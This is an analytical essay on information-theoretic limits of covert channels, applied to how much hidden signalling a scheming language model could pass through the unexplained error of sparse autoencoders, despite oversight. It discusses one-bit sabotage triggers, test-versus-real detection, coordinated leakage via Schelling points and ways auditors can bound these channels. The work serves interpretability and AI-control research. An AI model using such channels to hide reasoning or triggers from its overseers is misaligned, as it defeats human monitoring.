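Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, objected that the average uncertainty can stay high even when the adversary has a good chance of guessing the secret in one try. He proposed starting from that chance instead. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its likeliest value, and the vulnerability that remains after the adversary sees the output is an average over outputs:

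$$V(X) = \max_x P(x), \qquad V(X \mid Y) = \sum_y P(y)\max_x P(x \mid y).$$

Min-entropy is $\log_2 (1/V)$, which turns the probability into bits. The min-entropy leakage is then the logarithm of the factor by which the output improves the adversary's chance:

$$\log_2 \frac{V(X \mid Y)}{V(X)}.$$

Smith gives a pair of programs that the two measures rank in opposite orders. The secret is a 16-bit number, with all 65,536 values equally likely. Program A prints the whole secret if its last three bits are zeros, and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints only the last three bits.

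| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon leakage | 2.17 bits | 3 bits |
| Chance of guessing the secret in one try | 12.5% | 0.012% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 13 bits | 3 bits |

Program B is worse by Shannon's measure, but program A reveals the entire secret one time in eight, so its adversary is about a thousand times as likely to guess right. Shannon's measure doesn't reflect this because it is an average, and program A reveals very little the other seven times.

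Smith points out that min-entropy leakage can also be the same for programs that pose different risks. A program that prints all but the last three bits of the secret leaks 13 bits by his measure, like program A. An adversary with eight guesses always succeeds against that program but usually fails against program A. If one wrong guess sets off an alarm, program A may be more dangerous, because the adversary knows when he has the secret and can avoid guessing when he doesn't. Small leaks of equal size can combine differently, too. Testing whether a secret equals some number leaks one bit, and so does testing whether it is at most some number. But ten tests of the first kind can sort the possible secrets into only 11 groups, while ten of the second kind can sort them into 1,024.

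Which leak is worse therefore depends on what the adversary wants, and Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, made that an explicit part of the measure. A gain function $g(w,x)$ gives the benefit of making guess $w$ when the secret is $x$. The adversary picks the guess with the highest expected gain, first without the output and then with it:

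$$V_g(X) = \max_w \sum_x P(x)\,g(w,x), \qquad V_g(X \mid Y) = \sum_y P(y)\max_w \sum_x P(x \mid y)\,g(w,x).$$

The leakage is again the logarithm of the ratio. If $g$ is 1 for an exactly correct guess and 0 for any other, this is Smith's measure. Other choices of $g$ can reward a close guess, or a guess about part of the secret or one of its properties, such as whether a patient has a particular disease.

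An evaluator rarely knows the adversary's gain function, but may not need to. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues) restates the Miracle Theorem, under which a channel with small min-capacity has small leakage for every gain function and every distribution of the secret. Min-capacity is the channel's largest min-entropy leakage over all such distributions. For example, a program with only two possible outputs can at most double the adversary's expected gain. *An Operational Approach* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines a measure with a similar purpose, called maximal leakage. It is the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the chance of guessing any function of the secret, including the most damaging yes-or-no fact.

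These guarantees hold in the worst case, but they limit only the factor by which a leak can raise an adversary's expected gain. If a yes-or-no fact is as likely to be true as false, the adversary starts with a 50% chance of guessing it, and one leaked bit can double that to certainty. The guarantees also require that gains are never negative. For example, an attacker might gain 1 by striking when nobody is watching, which is 1% of the time, and lose 100 by striking when somebody is. Without any information, the attacker does best never to strike and gains zero. One reliable bit about whether anyone is watching raises the average gain to 0.01, and no finite factor can raise zero to 0.01. A scheming model that behaves well only because it might be in a test is in much the same position.

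### Senders that choose what to leak

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, considers what happens when the program handling the secret can reason about which part of it to leak. He starts from Lampson's customer, who now can't recalculate the bill and can check only that it looks roughly plausible. The customer is still guaranteed that the program's owner can learn no more than the capacity of a bill multiplied by the number of bills. Schroeder de Witt accepts this limit on information but claims that it need not limit harm if the program and its owner are strategic, meaning that each can reason about what the other will do.

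The program and its owner can coordinate on what to leak even if they never agreed on a code. Suppose both can identify the most damaging fact in a customer's record as whether she is likely to default on a loan. Because that fact stands out, each can predict that the other will pick it, just as two people who lose each other in a town may both go to the station. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. Since the owner can already infer the question, the channel only has to carry the answer, which is at most one bit.

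According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if someone also establishes at least one of the following:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too little knowledge to single out a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The third condition is easy to meet when the harm is spread over many bits, and he grants that the older reasoning then applies unchanged. For example, a thief stealing a large AI model needs nearly all of its weights. At 100 bits per second, which the Orange Book called a high rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than 2,500 years to leak. The sender's skill makes no difference, because no small part of the file is worth much without the rest.

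The argument is largely right for short secrets, but it has a few weak points. One is its contrast between ordinary programs and strategic agents. Schroeder de Witt writes that an ordinary program has no reason to leak a credit score rather than some arbitrary piece of the record. But someone who writes a Trojan horse does have a reason, and can write that choice into the program. In 1994, Moskowitz and Kang were already worried about short, very sensitive messages. A learned agent can also choose what to leak after it has seen the data, without prior arrangement, and an inspector can't find that choice by reading the agent's code.

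The third condition is also too weak as Schroeder de Witt states it. Suppose the harmful fact is equally likely to be true or false, so that its entropy is one bit, and the channel gets the answer wrong 10% of the time. The channel's capacity is about 0.53 bits, which is below the entropy, yet the receiver is right 90% of the time. Limiting the receiver to 60% accuracy would require a capacity of no more than about 0.03 bits, and 51% would require about 0.0003 bits. He seems to recognise this elsewhere in the note, where he writes that the channel would have to carry almost no information about the fact. The limit also has to apply to the total sent for as long as the fact remains sensitive, because even a channel at 0.1 bits per second, the lowest threshold in the US guideline, can send one bit in ten seconds.

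Schroeder de Witt also considers the objection that this is merely compression, which capacity has always allowed for. He agrees that the mechanism can be described this way, but says the new problem is that the agents choose which information to keep by how much damage it will do. Gain functions can express that damage if the evaluator knows what the receiver can do with the information. The harm from one bit depends heavily on what the receiver can do with it. For example, if a lender cannot refuse a loan, telling the lender that the customer may default does the customer little harm. He therefore wants security arguments to cover which joint actions remain possible after a leak, as well as how much can leak.

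Schroeder de Witt expects agents to gain more than overseers as both become more capable. He argues that a more capable overseer mainly gets better at reading messages, probing for channels and reducing capacity, while more capable agents get better at hiding messages and at picking the bits that matter. He gives no measurements, so it is unclear how large the imbalance would be in practice.

### Selecting a behaviour and computing one

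His argument concerns two agents connected by a channel. Inside a single network, the sending and receiving layers don't have to be strategic, because their shared training can fix a signal's meaning in advance, much as the author of a Trojan horse does. The first two conditions therefore help an auditor little. The third condition is about bits, and it matters what those bits are used for.

Let $v$ be everything that an explanation describes in the activations passing between two layers, and let $m$ be what the unexplained part carries, limited to $k$ bits. The later layers compute some output $f(v,m)$. For any given $v$, $m$ can take at most $2^k$ values, so there are at most $2^k$ possible outputs. With one bit, one output might be an honest answer and the other the start of an act of sabotage, and the weights of the later layers already determine both. The $k$-bit limit restricts how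 many behaviours the unexplained part can select among, but not how elaborate each one is.

A trigger needs only one bit. If training has built a harmful routine into the later layers, the unexplained part only has to carry the signal to run it. The bit might encode whether a situation is real or staged, which is the information that affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the blackmail test. To rule out triggers by counting bits, an auditor would need a limit far below one bit over the whole period in which the model could act. Even then, a limit on activations wouldn't apply to the routine itself, which is in the weights.

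Working out something new in several steps requires passing intermediate results from one step to the next. Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. If the early layers identify the animal and the late layers look up its legs, the message between them has to distinguish a spider from every other animal that might have been the answer. For a thousand equally likely animals that takes about ten bits, and a one-bit message would fail on nearly all of them. The early layers could instead send the number of legs, which takes fewer than three bits if the choices are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. But then they have to do the lookup themselves, so the limit on message size moves the computation to an earlier layer without preventing it.

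The same reasoning applies to a plan for a situation that training did not anticipate. Keeping track of which of 20 independent options are still open takes up to 20 bits, and a 10-bit message can distinguish only 1,024 of the roughly one million combinations. A tight limit on bits may therefore constrain planning even though it does almost nothing against triggers. How much it does so depends on the network, because later layers can sometimes recompute a result instead of receiving it, if enough layers remain. Part of the plan may also be carried inside $v$, in details where the explanation is slightly wrong.

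The bits also add up as the model writes. Even a limit of one bit per token allows 10,000 bits to pass over an answer of 10,000 tokens, which is more than enough to hold the record of twenty options and revise it many times.

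## The error left by sparse autoencoders, in variance and in bits

To quantify what the unexplained part of a model can carry, an auditor needs a precise definition of that part. One option is the error term of a sparse autoencoder, which is the activation minus the reconstruction. Anyone with the model and the autoencoder can compute it for every token. Researchers usually report its size as a share of variance, and this share differs considerably between layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Google's published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model. On the paper's prompts, the autoencoders left 6% of the variance unexplained at the earliest layer and 53% at a layer near the end.

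Information theory offers a way to convert such a share into bits. The makeup of the error also matters, because error from the autoencoder's own inaccuracy might seem less worrying than features nobody has found.

### What the error term contains

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, with diminishing returns. Researchers at OpenAI fitted a curve to the errors of autoencoders of many sizes for a model in the GPT-4 series, and the best fit was a power law plus a constant. The constant suggests that some error would remain no matter how large the dictionary became.

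Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out what the error is made of. They used published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

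Let $M$ be the matrix that makes $Mx$ the best prediction of the error term $e$ from the activation $x$. Then $Mx$ is the linear error, and $e - Mx$ is the nonlinear error. The nonlinear share is the variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction:

$$U_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-(\hat{x}+Mx)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

Engels and colleagues then divided the linear part in two by extrapolation. Let $U(n)$ be the fraction of variance unexplained with a dictionary of $n$ entries, and let $U_\infty$ be the value at which the fitted curve levels off. Then

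$$U(n) = \underbrace{U(n)-U_\infty}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{U_\infty-U_{\text{nonlinear}}}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{U_{\text{nonlinear}}}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

Absent features are those that a larger dictionary would include. The middle term is error that would remain even with an enormous dictionary but that a linear map could recover. The boundary between these two is the least certain part of the breakdown because it depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the largest dictionary anyone has trained.

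Much of the error was predictable. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, explained 70–95% of the variance in the size of the error across tokens. Linear maps explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself, and explained less for larger dictionaries. Large autoencoders also mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones.

The nonlinear error was harder to reduce. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, its share stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, if the average number of active features was held fixed. The share fell when more features could be active at once, and at other layers it also seemed to fall somewhat with dictionary size. A better method of choosing the active features cut the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

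Engels and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder creates most of the nonlinear error by getting the strengths and directions of known features slightly wrong. They checked their method on artificial data, where they could control the amount of each kind of error. When they added noise to the reconstruction to imitate the autoencoder's mistakes, the estimated nonlinear error rose with the noise (correlation 0.90). A similar check with random vectors in place of realistic features failed, so their interpretation depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations.

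Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *The Geometric Wall*. A network may represent some properties along a curved surface, such as a circle for the days of the week. A sparse autoencoder adds up a few straight directions, which can match a curved surface closely near one point but less well further away. They fitted scaling curves to 844 autoencoders covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found that curvature was the best single predictor of how quickly error falls as the dictionary grows.

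In real models, layers with more curvature also tend to need more dimensions, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces to vary the two separately. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. Autoencoders rebuilt the flat surfaces almost perfectly. The evidence from the Gemma models is more limited, because only six layers had autoencoders in enough sizes to estimate an error floor.

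Training an autoencoder on a narrower subject also reduces the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. On medical text, these explained 15–20% more of the variance than Google's general-purpose autoencoders with the same number of features. The remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear, which suggests that much of the linear error in the general-purpose autoencoders came from medical features they had no room for. An auditor would get this improvement only on the subject the autoencoder was trained on, and a scheming model's reasoning may fall outside it.

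None of these findings shows that the error is harmless. An autoencoder computes its reconstruction from the activation, so the error term is a fixed function of the activation, and a linear regression measures only how simple that function is. If a model represented "this is a test" as a direction that the dictionary lacks, that direction would be part of the linear error, and a probe could predict it very well. Similarly, an auditor who can predict the size of the error learns which tokens the autoencoder handles badly, but not what the model represents at those tokens.

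Even error that comes from the autoencoder's own mistakes could hide information. If the autoencoder gets a feature's strength wrong by 5%, the true strength is still in the activation, and later layers can read it. A message encoded in small adjustments to the strengths of familiar features would look exactly like inaccurate reconstruction.

### From variance to bits

Suppose a sender varies a single number with variance $S$, and the receiver sees the number after someone has added Gaussian noise with variance $N$. The receiver can tell apart roughly $\sqrt{1+S/N}$ levels, and the capacity is the logarithm of that. For an activation with $d$ dimensions and independent noise in each, Shannon's formula gives

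$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S_i}{N_i}\right)$$

bits per token. Here the sender is the earlier layers of the network, the receiver is the later layers, and the signal is the error term. The fraction of variance unexplained fixes the total of the $S_i$ but not how they are distributed over the dimensions.

If the noise variance is equal in every dimension, the worst case is a signal whose variance is also spread equally, because each further unit of variance in the same dimension adds fewer bits. Take two dimensions, each with a noise variance of 1, and a total signal variance of 2. Splitting the signal variance equally gives $2\times\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, while putting it all in one dimension gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 3 \approx 0.79$ bits. An upper bound therefore has to assume the even spread unless someone can rule it out. Uneven noise would not help the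 auditor, because a sender who knew where the noise was weakest could put more of the signal there.

Gemma 2 9B has activations with 3,584 dimensions. Suppose that an autoencoder leaves 20% of their variance unexplained, and that later layers tolerate noise of 1% of the total variance, spread evenly. Then

$$C = 3{,}584 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{0.20}{0.01}\right) \approx 7{,}900 \text{ bits per token}.$$

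Each dimension carries only about 2.2 bits, so later layers have to distinguish four or five levels, but there are thousands of dimensions. The model's visible output carries far less, at most 18 bits per token, because Gemma 2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 256,000. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, the unexplained part could carry nearly 400,000 bits per second, about 4,000 times the rate that the Orange Book called high.

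This figure is for one layer, and the figures for different layers can't be added together. Information that passes from the early layers to the late ones has to cross every layer in between, so the layer with the lowest capacity limits how much gets through. The bits do add up across tokens, to about a megabyte for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

A better autoencoder reduces the capacity surprisingly slowly:

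| Variance unexplained | Capacity per token, with noise at 1% of the variance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10,200 bits |
| 20% | 7,900 bits |
| 10% | 6,200 bits |
| 5% | 4,600 bits |
| 1% | 1,800 bits |
| 0.1% | 250 bits |
| 0.01% | 26 bits |
| 0.0004% | 1 bit |

Raising the explained variance from 80% to 90% halves the error but removes only about a fifth of the capacity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that unexplained variance in Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, ranges from 6% at an earlier layer to 53% at a later one. This would allow about 3,200 bits per token at the earlier layer and 6,600 at the later one, so capacity only about doubles while unexplained variance grows nearly ninefold.

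Getting below one bit per token would require an unexplained share of about 0.0004%. This is close to the rounding error in the 16-bit number format in which Delisle and Tan ran the Gemma models, so the explanation would have to match the activations almost as exactly as the computer stores them. Larger dictionaries are not a realistic way to get there. Zaher and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on GPT-4, in which the error shrinks with dictionary size $n$ in proportion to $n^{-0.181}$ when 50 features are active. At that rate, halving the error takes a dictionary 46 times as large, and reducing it from 20% to 0.0004% would take one about $10^{26}$ times as large, even if the curve never levelled off.

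The percentage of variance left unexplained also depends on whether the total includes the model's dominant direction, which holds about 69% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for that model left 6.7% of the total variance unexplained, but 21.7% of the variance outside that direction. The formula gives about 5,300 bits if the noise is 1% of the total variance, and about 8,100 if it is 1% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Including or excluding this direction therefore changes the result more than many improvements to the autoencoder would.

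Knowing how the error is spread across directions would tighten the bound much more than reducing the error's size. If all of the unexplained 20% lay along a single direction, it could carry only about 8 bits per token, and if it lay along 100 directions, about 470 bits. An auditor who could prove that later layers receive the error only along a few known directions would have a bound far below 7,900 bits.

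Current evidence doesn't support this hope. Delisle and Tan set aside the dominant direction in Gemma 2 9B's activations and chose a fixed set of 64 other directions to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. The set missed 52% of that variance, so the activations vary in many more than 64 ways. A fixed set of directions also describes only what a model did on the text researchers tested.

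Sparse autoencoders are particularly bad at capturing a signal spread evenly across many dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that a code with a fixed number of active features captures a vanishing share of such a signal as the number of dimensions grows. For example, the 64 largest of 3,584 independent Gaussian coordinates hold about 13% of the total variance. The proof assumes a dictionary of perpendicular directions, and a real dictionary with many more entries might do somewhat better. Still, a message that makes the fullest use of the channel would mostly end up in a sparse autoencoder's error term.

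A message is hidden only if the auditor can't work it out from the explained part. If half of the error's variance were predictable from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, only the other half could carry a hidden message, and the limit would fall from 7,900 to 6,200 bits. On the one autoencoder they tested, Engels and colleagues could predict 50% of the nonlinear error from $\hat{x}$. Their higher figures for the linear error don't lower the limit, because those regressions predicted the error from the full activation $x$, which already contains it.

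### How much of the capacity a model can use

The calculation shows that variance explained is nearly useless as a limit on capacity, but not that any model uses that capacity. Much of the error may be imprecision that has no effect on later layers, and any part that does affect them may contribute only to ordinary word prediction.

One experiment suggests that models can at least read thousands of bits from a single vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) kept a model's weights fixed and placed one extra vector at the start of its input. They adjusted the numbers in that vector until the model could reproduce a chosen passage from it. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from one vector with at least 99% accuracy.

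The model can predict many of those tokens from the ones before, so the number of tokens overstates how much information the vector holds. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction averaged about 4,900 bits for passages from books. For random words, the longest passage was about half as long, but the reduction was similar, at about 4,500 bits. The limit thus seems to be on information more than on length. It ranged from about 400 bits for the smallest model they tested to 4,900 for Llama.

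These measurements put a lower bound on how much one vector can pass to the layers above it. However, this vector enters at the bottom of the network and the researchers could set its numbers freely, whereas an error term has to share its layer with the explained part. An outside optimisation process also searched for the vector separately for each passage, and the experiment doesn't show that a model's own early layers could produce one like it.

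Reading a text back is also easier than reasoning with it. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) repeated the procedure, adding tokens one by one until the reconstruction was perfect, then tested whether the model could still do other tasks with the compressed text. The model's abilities did not survive, as they should have if the vector held the text's meaning in a usable form. The vector tended to work by capturing most of the model's attention. *Progressive Cramming* concludes that a vector can steer a model into reciting a passage without giving it information that it can use flexibly. A plan would need that flexibility, but a trigger would not.

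In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information activations carry during ordinary use. They trained an autoencoder whose internal units are either on or off, so their entropy in bits is easy to estimate, and applied it to Llama 3.2 1B on 262,144 texts. At each layer, the entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which took more tokens in deeper layers. The estimates in their experiments reached around 1,000 bits, whereas an activation vector of this model could hold 32,768 bits in 16-bit format.

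In a second test, they gave the model a sentiment task with varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt. More examples made the model more accurate but lowered the entropy of the activation it answered from. A model can evidently improve at a task by discarding information, so the number of bits in use is a poor guide to how capable it is.

These estimates have two main weaknesses as evidence about hidden cognition. They leave out any information that the on-or-off code fails to reconstruct, which is the information an auditor would worry about. They also describe typical text, so a model that used its spare capacity only rarely would get almost the same result. The gap between 1,000 and 32,768 bits is therefore some evidence that models leave most of their capacity idle, but it can't serve as a bound.

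Developers also have reasons to make models use more of this capacity. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) describes an agent (a model that acts through software tools) that receives the tools' output as vectors instead of text. If a model can use $d_{\text{eff}}$ dimensions of a vector and distinguish $B$ levels in each, then $m$ vectors carry $m\,d_{\text{eff}}\log_2 B$ bits, compared with at most $m\log_2|\mathcal{V}|$ for $m$ tokens from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. With Gemma's vocabulary, vectors carry more than tokens once a model can read 18 dimensions at two levels each. Training an agent to exploit this advantage would also train it to use dense vectors that people can't read.

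### Adding noise

The calculation assumes 1% noise, which a network normally doesn't have. Apart from small numerical effects, a network computes the same activation every time it receives the same input, and with no noise the formula gives an infinite capacity. An auditor can't get a real bound by setting $N$ to the amount of noise a model tolerates before its predictions get worse, because a model that works well with 1% noise may still be able to use finer detail when the noise is absent. For the bound to hold, the auditor has to add the noise each time the model runs, and the model must have no way of predicting it.

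With that noise in place, 7,900 bits per token is a true upper bound for the layer, provided that the error stays within 20% of the variance in use. Adding more noise lowers the bound, though again slowly. It falls to about 2,800 bits with noise at 10% of the variance of the activations, and to about 470 with noise equal to that variance. Lowering it to one bit would take noise of about 500 times the variance, which would also destroy the explained part of the model.

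Noise of a given size harms a model's performance more in some directions than in others. Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, found that the errors of sparse autoencoders damage a model's predictions more than random perturbations of the same size. Engels and colleagues cite later work in which this gap disappeared when the random perturbations were replaced with differences between two real activations. Models thus seem more sensitive to changes in the directions in which their activations normally vary, and many other directions may have little effect on later layers.

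This makes the bound somewhat pessimistic, because a direction that no later layer reads can't carry a message. If later layers could read only a tenth of the dimensions, noise at the same level per dimension would leave a capacity of at most about 1,400 bits, even if the whole error moved into those dimensions. But it also limits what an auditor can gain by adding noise. The noise that a model tolerates easily falls mostly in directions that carried little information. Blocking a message in the directions that later layers read requires adding noise to those directions, which the model needs for its ordinary computation.

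### Coarser numbers

We can use the number format to bound how much information an activation carries, without any assumptions about noise. A vector of 3,584 numbers in a 16-bit format can carry at most $3{,}584 \times 16 = 57{,}344$ bits. This holds for every input and every strategy, so it is the firmest limit available for a single activation. It is about 3,200 times what one of Gemma's output tokens can carry.

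Coarser formats lower the ceiling in proportion:

| Bits per number | Ceiling per token at one layer |
|---|---|
| 16 | 57,344 bits |
| 8 | 28,672 bits |
| 4 | 14,336 bits |
| 1 | 3,584 bits |

Developers run some large models with 8-bit activations to save memory and time, so the first reduction would probably hurt performance only slightly. Going much further would be harder because, in many models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, and a format with few levels either clips those values or leaves very little resolution for everything else. Even storing one bit per number, which would probably ruin the performance of a model not trained for it, leaves a ceiling of thousands of bits, because the number of coordinates stays the same.

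Rounding doesn't reliably erase the error term while preserving the explained part. When the error accounts for 20% of the variance, the error in a typical coordinate is about 45% as large as the coordinate's normal variation. Rounding coarsely enough to remove errors that large would leave the coordinate with only a few levels. Even smaller errors can survive, because a tiny change can push a number across the boundary between two levels.

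The auditor can also discard the error term and pass only the reconstruction to the next layer, though this makes the model somewhat less capable. The error term's capacity is then zero, but the reconstruction still carries information that the auditor might not read. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders use 64 active features per token, and the strengths of these features can hold up to 1,024 bits in a 16-bit format. A description that lists each feature as "weak" or "strong" captures one bit of each strength. Rounding every strength to four levels would reduce the 1,024 bits to 128, and the auditor could then record all of them, along with the roughly 590 bits that specify which 64 of the 14,336 features are active.

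## How much of a model's ability lies in the unexplained part

Discarding the error term also lets the auditor measure how much the model relied on it, at least on the text the auditor tried, by how far performance drops when the model runs on the explained part alone. Researchers usually report this drop as loss recovered. A model can score high on this measure and still have lost much of its ability, and researchers have long disagreed about how high the score would have to be before an auditor could rely on it.

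### Why the baseline matters

A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over many tokens, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Let $L$ be the original model's loss, $L_{\text{exp}}$ its loss when an explanation replaces one of its components, and $L_{\text{base}}$ the loss of a crude baseline. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{exp}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L}.$$

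Suppose a large model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 when it runs on an autoencoder's reconstructions. A much smaller and weaker model has a loss of 3.0. The scores of both depend heavily on the baseline (the numbers are invented, but not wildly unrealistic):

| Baseline | Its loss | Score of the explanation | Score of the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations set to zero | 13 | 98.2% | 90.9% |
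| Prediction from word frequencies alone | 7 | 96% | 80% |
| The small model | 3 | 80% | 0% |

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, ran this test on GPT-4. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, then ran the model with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of that layer's activations. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against a baseline with the activations set to zero. The researchers thought this score made the autoencoder look better than it was, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a very poor explanation scores well.

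Instead, they asked how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss from scratch. For GPT-4 running on the reconstructions, it was 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The missing 1.8% therefore corresponded to a 90% cut in compute, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows that even a slight rise in loss is equivalent to much less training. The 10% figure comes from one autoencoder at one layer in 2024, so it is weak evidence of how the best current methods would score.

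The figure was also generous, because it counts every feature, at its exact strength, as explained, whether or not anyone knows what the feature means. Descriptions of features can be badly wrong and still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automated scoring method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature responds to every "stop".

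### The argument for 99%

In the December 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research complained that an explanation can recover most of the loss without explaining anything about the parts of the model "that are actually smart". He said that GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019 that can barely keep a paragraph on topic, is already most of the way to GPT-4 in loss when measured against a baseline that fixes outputs at their average.

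Nanda suggested scoring explanations by how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 they cover. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the score. In the table above, 96% and 80% are scores for the same explanation, and someone still has to decide how high the score needs to be.

Greenblatt proposed that explanations of large models should recover about 99% of the loss. He estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98% of the loss on web text, measured from a baseline of single-token or token-pair frequencies, leaves a model no better than GPT-3.5, though he said he should double-check the numbers. An explanation that scores 98% could therefore miss everything that GPT-4 could do and GPT-3.5 could not. One that scores 90% might cover only abilities that nobody worried about. It might also cover some of GPT-4's new abilities, but the score would not show which.

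The best explanations of single components fell far short of this. Induction heads, a well-known kind of component, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Shlegeris guessed that a program doing exactly this would recover 10–20% of the loss that induction heads account for, and Greenblatt thought that matched Redwood's own experiments. Nanda's best example was a component in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat a word from earlier in the text. His students' explanation recovered 77% of the loss, or 30–40% in a more specific version, which Shlegeris did not regard as a complete explanation.

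Greenblatt worried that the unexplained part might hold most of what makes a component useful. For example, several neurons may respond to French text, but they can't all be doing the same job. Each probably does something more specific, which a researcher leaves out by labeling them all "French".

Even 99% is a weak guarantee, because loss, like variance explained, is an average over tokens. With the word-frequency baseline in the table, 99% leaves a gap of 0.05 in the average loss. The whole gap could come from one token in a hundred, where the explanation makes the correct token about 150 times less likely than the model does. A 1,000-token answer would have ten such tokens. The measure has probably also become less suitable since 2023. Models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining, and a model's skill at long tasks may have very little effect on how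 well it predicts ordinary web text.

### Replies to the argument

Nanda was unconvinced that an explanation needs to reach anything close to 99%, and said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if it did. He saw models as big stacks of boring heuristics that interact in messy ways, so he thought reaching 99% would be extraordinary even for someone who understood everything important.

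Part of his argument was that the test itself harms performance. Replacing a component's output puts the model in a state it never met in training. For instance, each layer rescales its input, so changing one component's output alters the scale of everything else. Two components may also partly cancel each other, and replacing only one leaves the other unopposed. Some of the lost performance would then come from the replacement procedure rather than from errors in the explanation. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this when the simpler reading is that the explanation is wrong in some important way. Greenblatt suggested that retraining the rest of the model around the explanation could, in theory, separate the two causes, because any performance that returned would have been lost to the procedure. But retraining could also teach the model to make up for something the explanation missed, so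 this test may be too lenient.

Nanda also argued that GPT-4 gets a few crucial things right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than being 1% better at everything, and that researchers might be able to find and explain those cases. His evidence came from much smaller models, in which the gains from greater size seemed to come less from uniform improvement than from more tokens being predicted almost perfectly. If he is right, loss recovered is a poor guide to how much of a model's ability has been explained, because an explanation could score 60% and cover all of the crucial cases, or score 99% and miss them.

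Shlegeris suggested a test that would suit this view. Researchers would pick a task that a large model does far better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and add the explanation to the small model. If the small model then closed 80% of the gap, the explanation would contain something the small model lacked. Greenblatt gave a similar example using programming problems, where he put GPT-4 at 50% and GPT-3.5 at 20%. He would be impressed by an explanation that reached 40%, which would close two-thirds of the gap. He expected this to be about as hard as reaching 98% on web text, because writing a program uses so much of the model. Nanda had a related worry about multiple-choice questions, which need factual knowledge that is probably spread over many layers.

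A higher score can also make an explanation less useful. In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, John Wentworth proposed studying the unexplained remainder until the total reached 99%, as other sciences do. Rohin Shah replied that researchers had tried this, but had to include such a large fraction of the model that the explanation was no longer simpler than the model itself. He suspected that the models themselves were messy, so better methods would not solve the problem. Wentworth blamed primitive methods and expected better ones to solve it. Shah also doubted that interpretability needs 99% to be useful, though he was pessimistic about listing every feature of a model to show that none is deceptive. Nanda shared his pessimism about that plan, which he thought would need something like 99.9%.

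The two sides were closer on this point than the argument about percentages suggests. Nanda's replies give good reasons to think that researchers can learn something from an explanation with a mediocre score. They don't help an auditor who wants to infer from a score that the unexplained part is harmless, because that inference requires evidence that the explained part contains all the crucial places.

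### Whether a full explanation would be enough

Greenblatt doubted that explaining even 100% of a model would rule out scheming. If researchers turned a model into a huge program in which every variable had a clear meaning and every line made sense by itself, the lines might still interact in ways nobody foresaw, and those interactions could amount to a scheme. An exception would be a program with a very clean overall organisation, which he thought very unlikely. Similarly, each function in a large human-written program can look correct while the system as a whole has a security hole.

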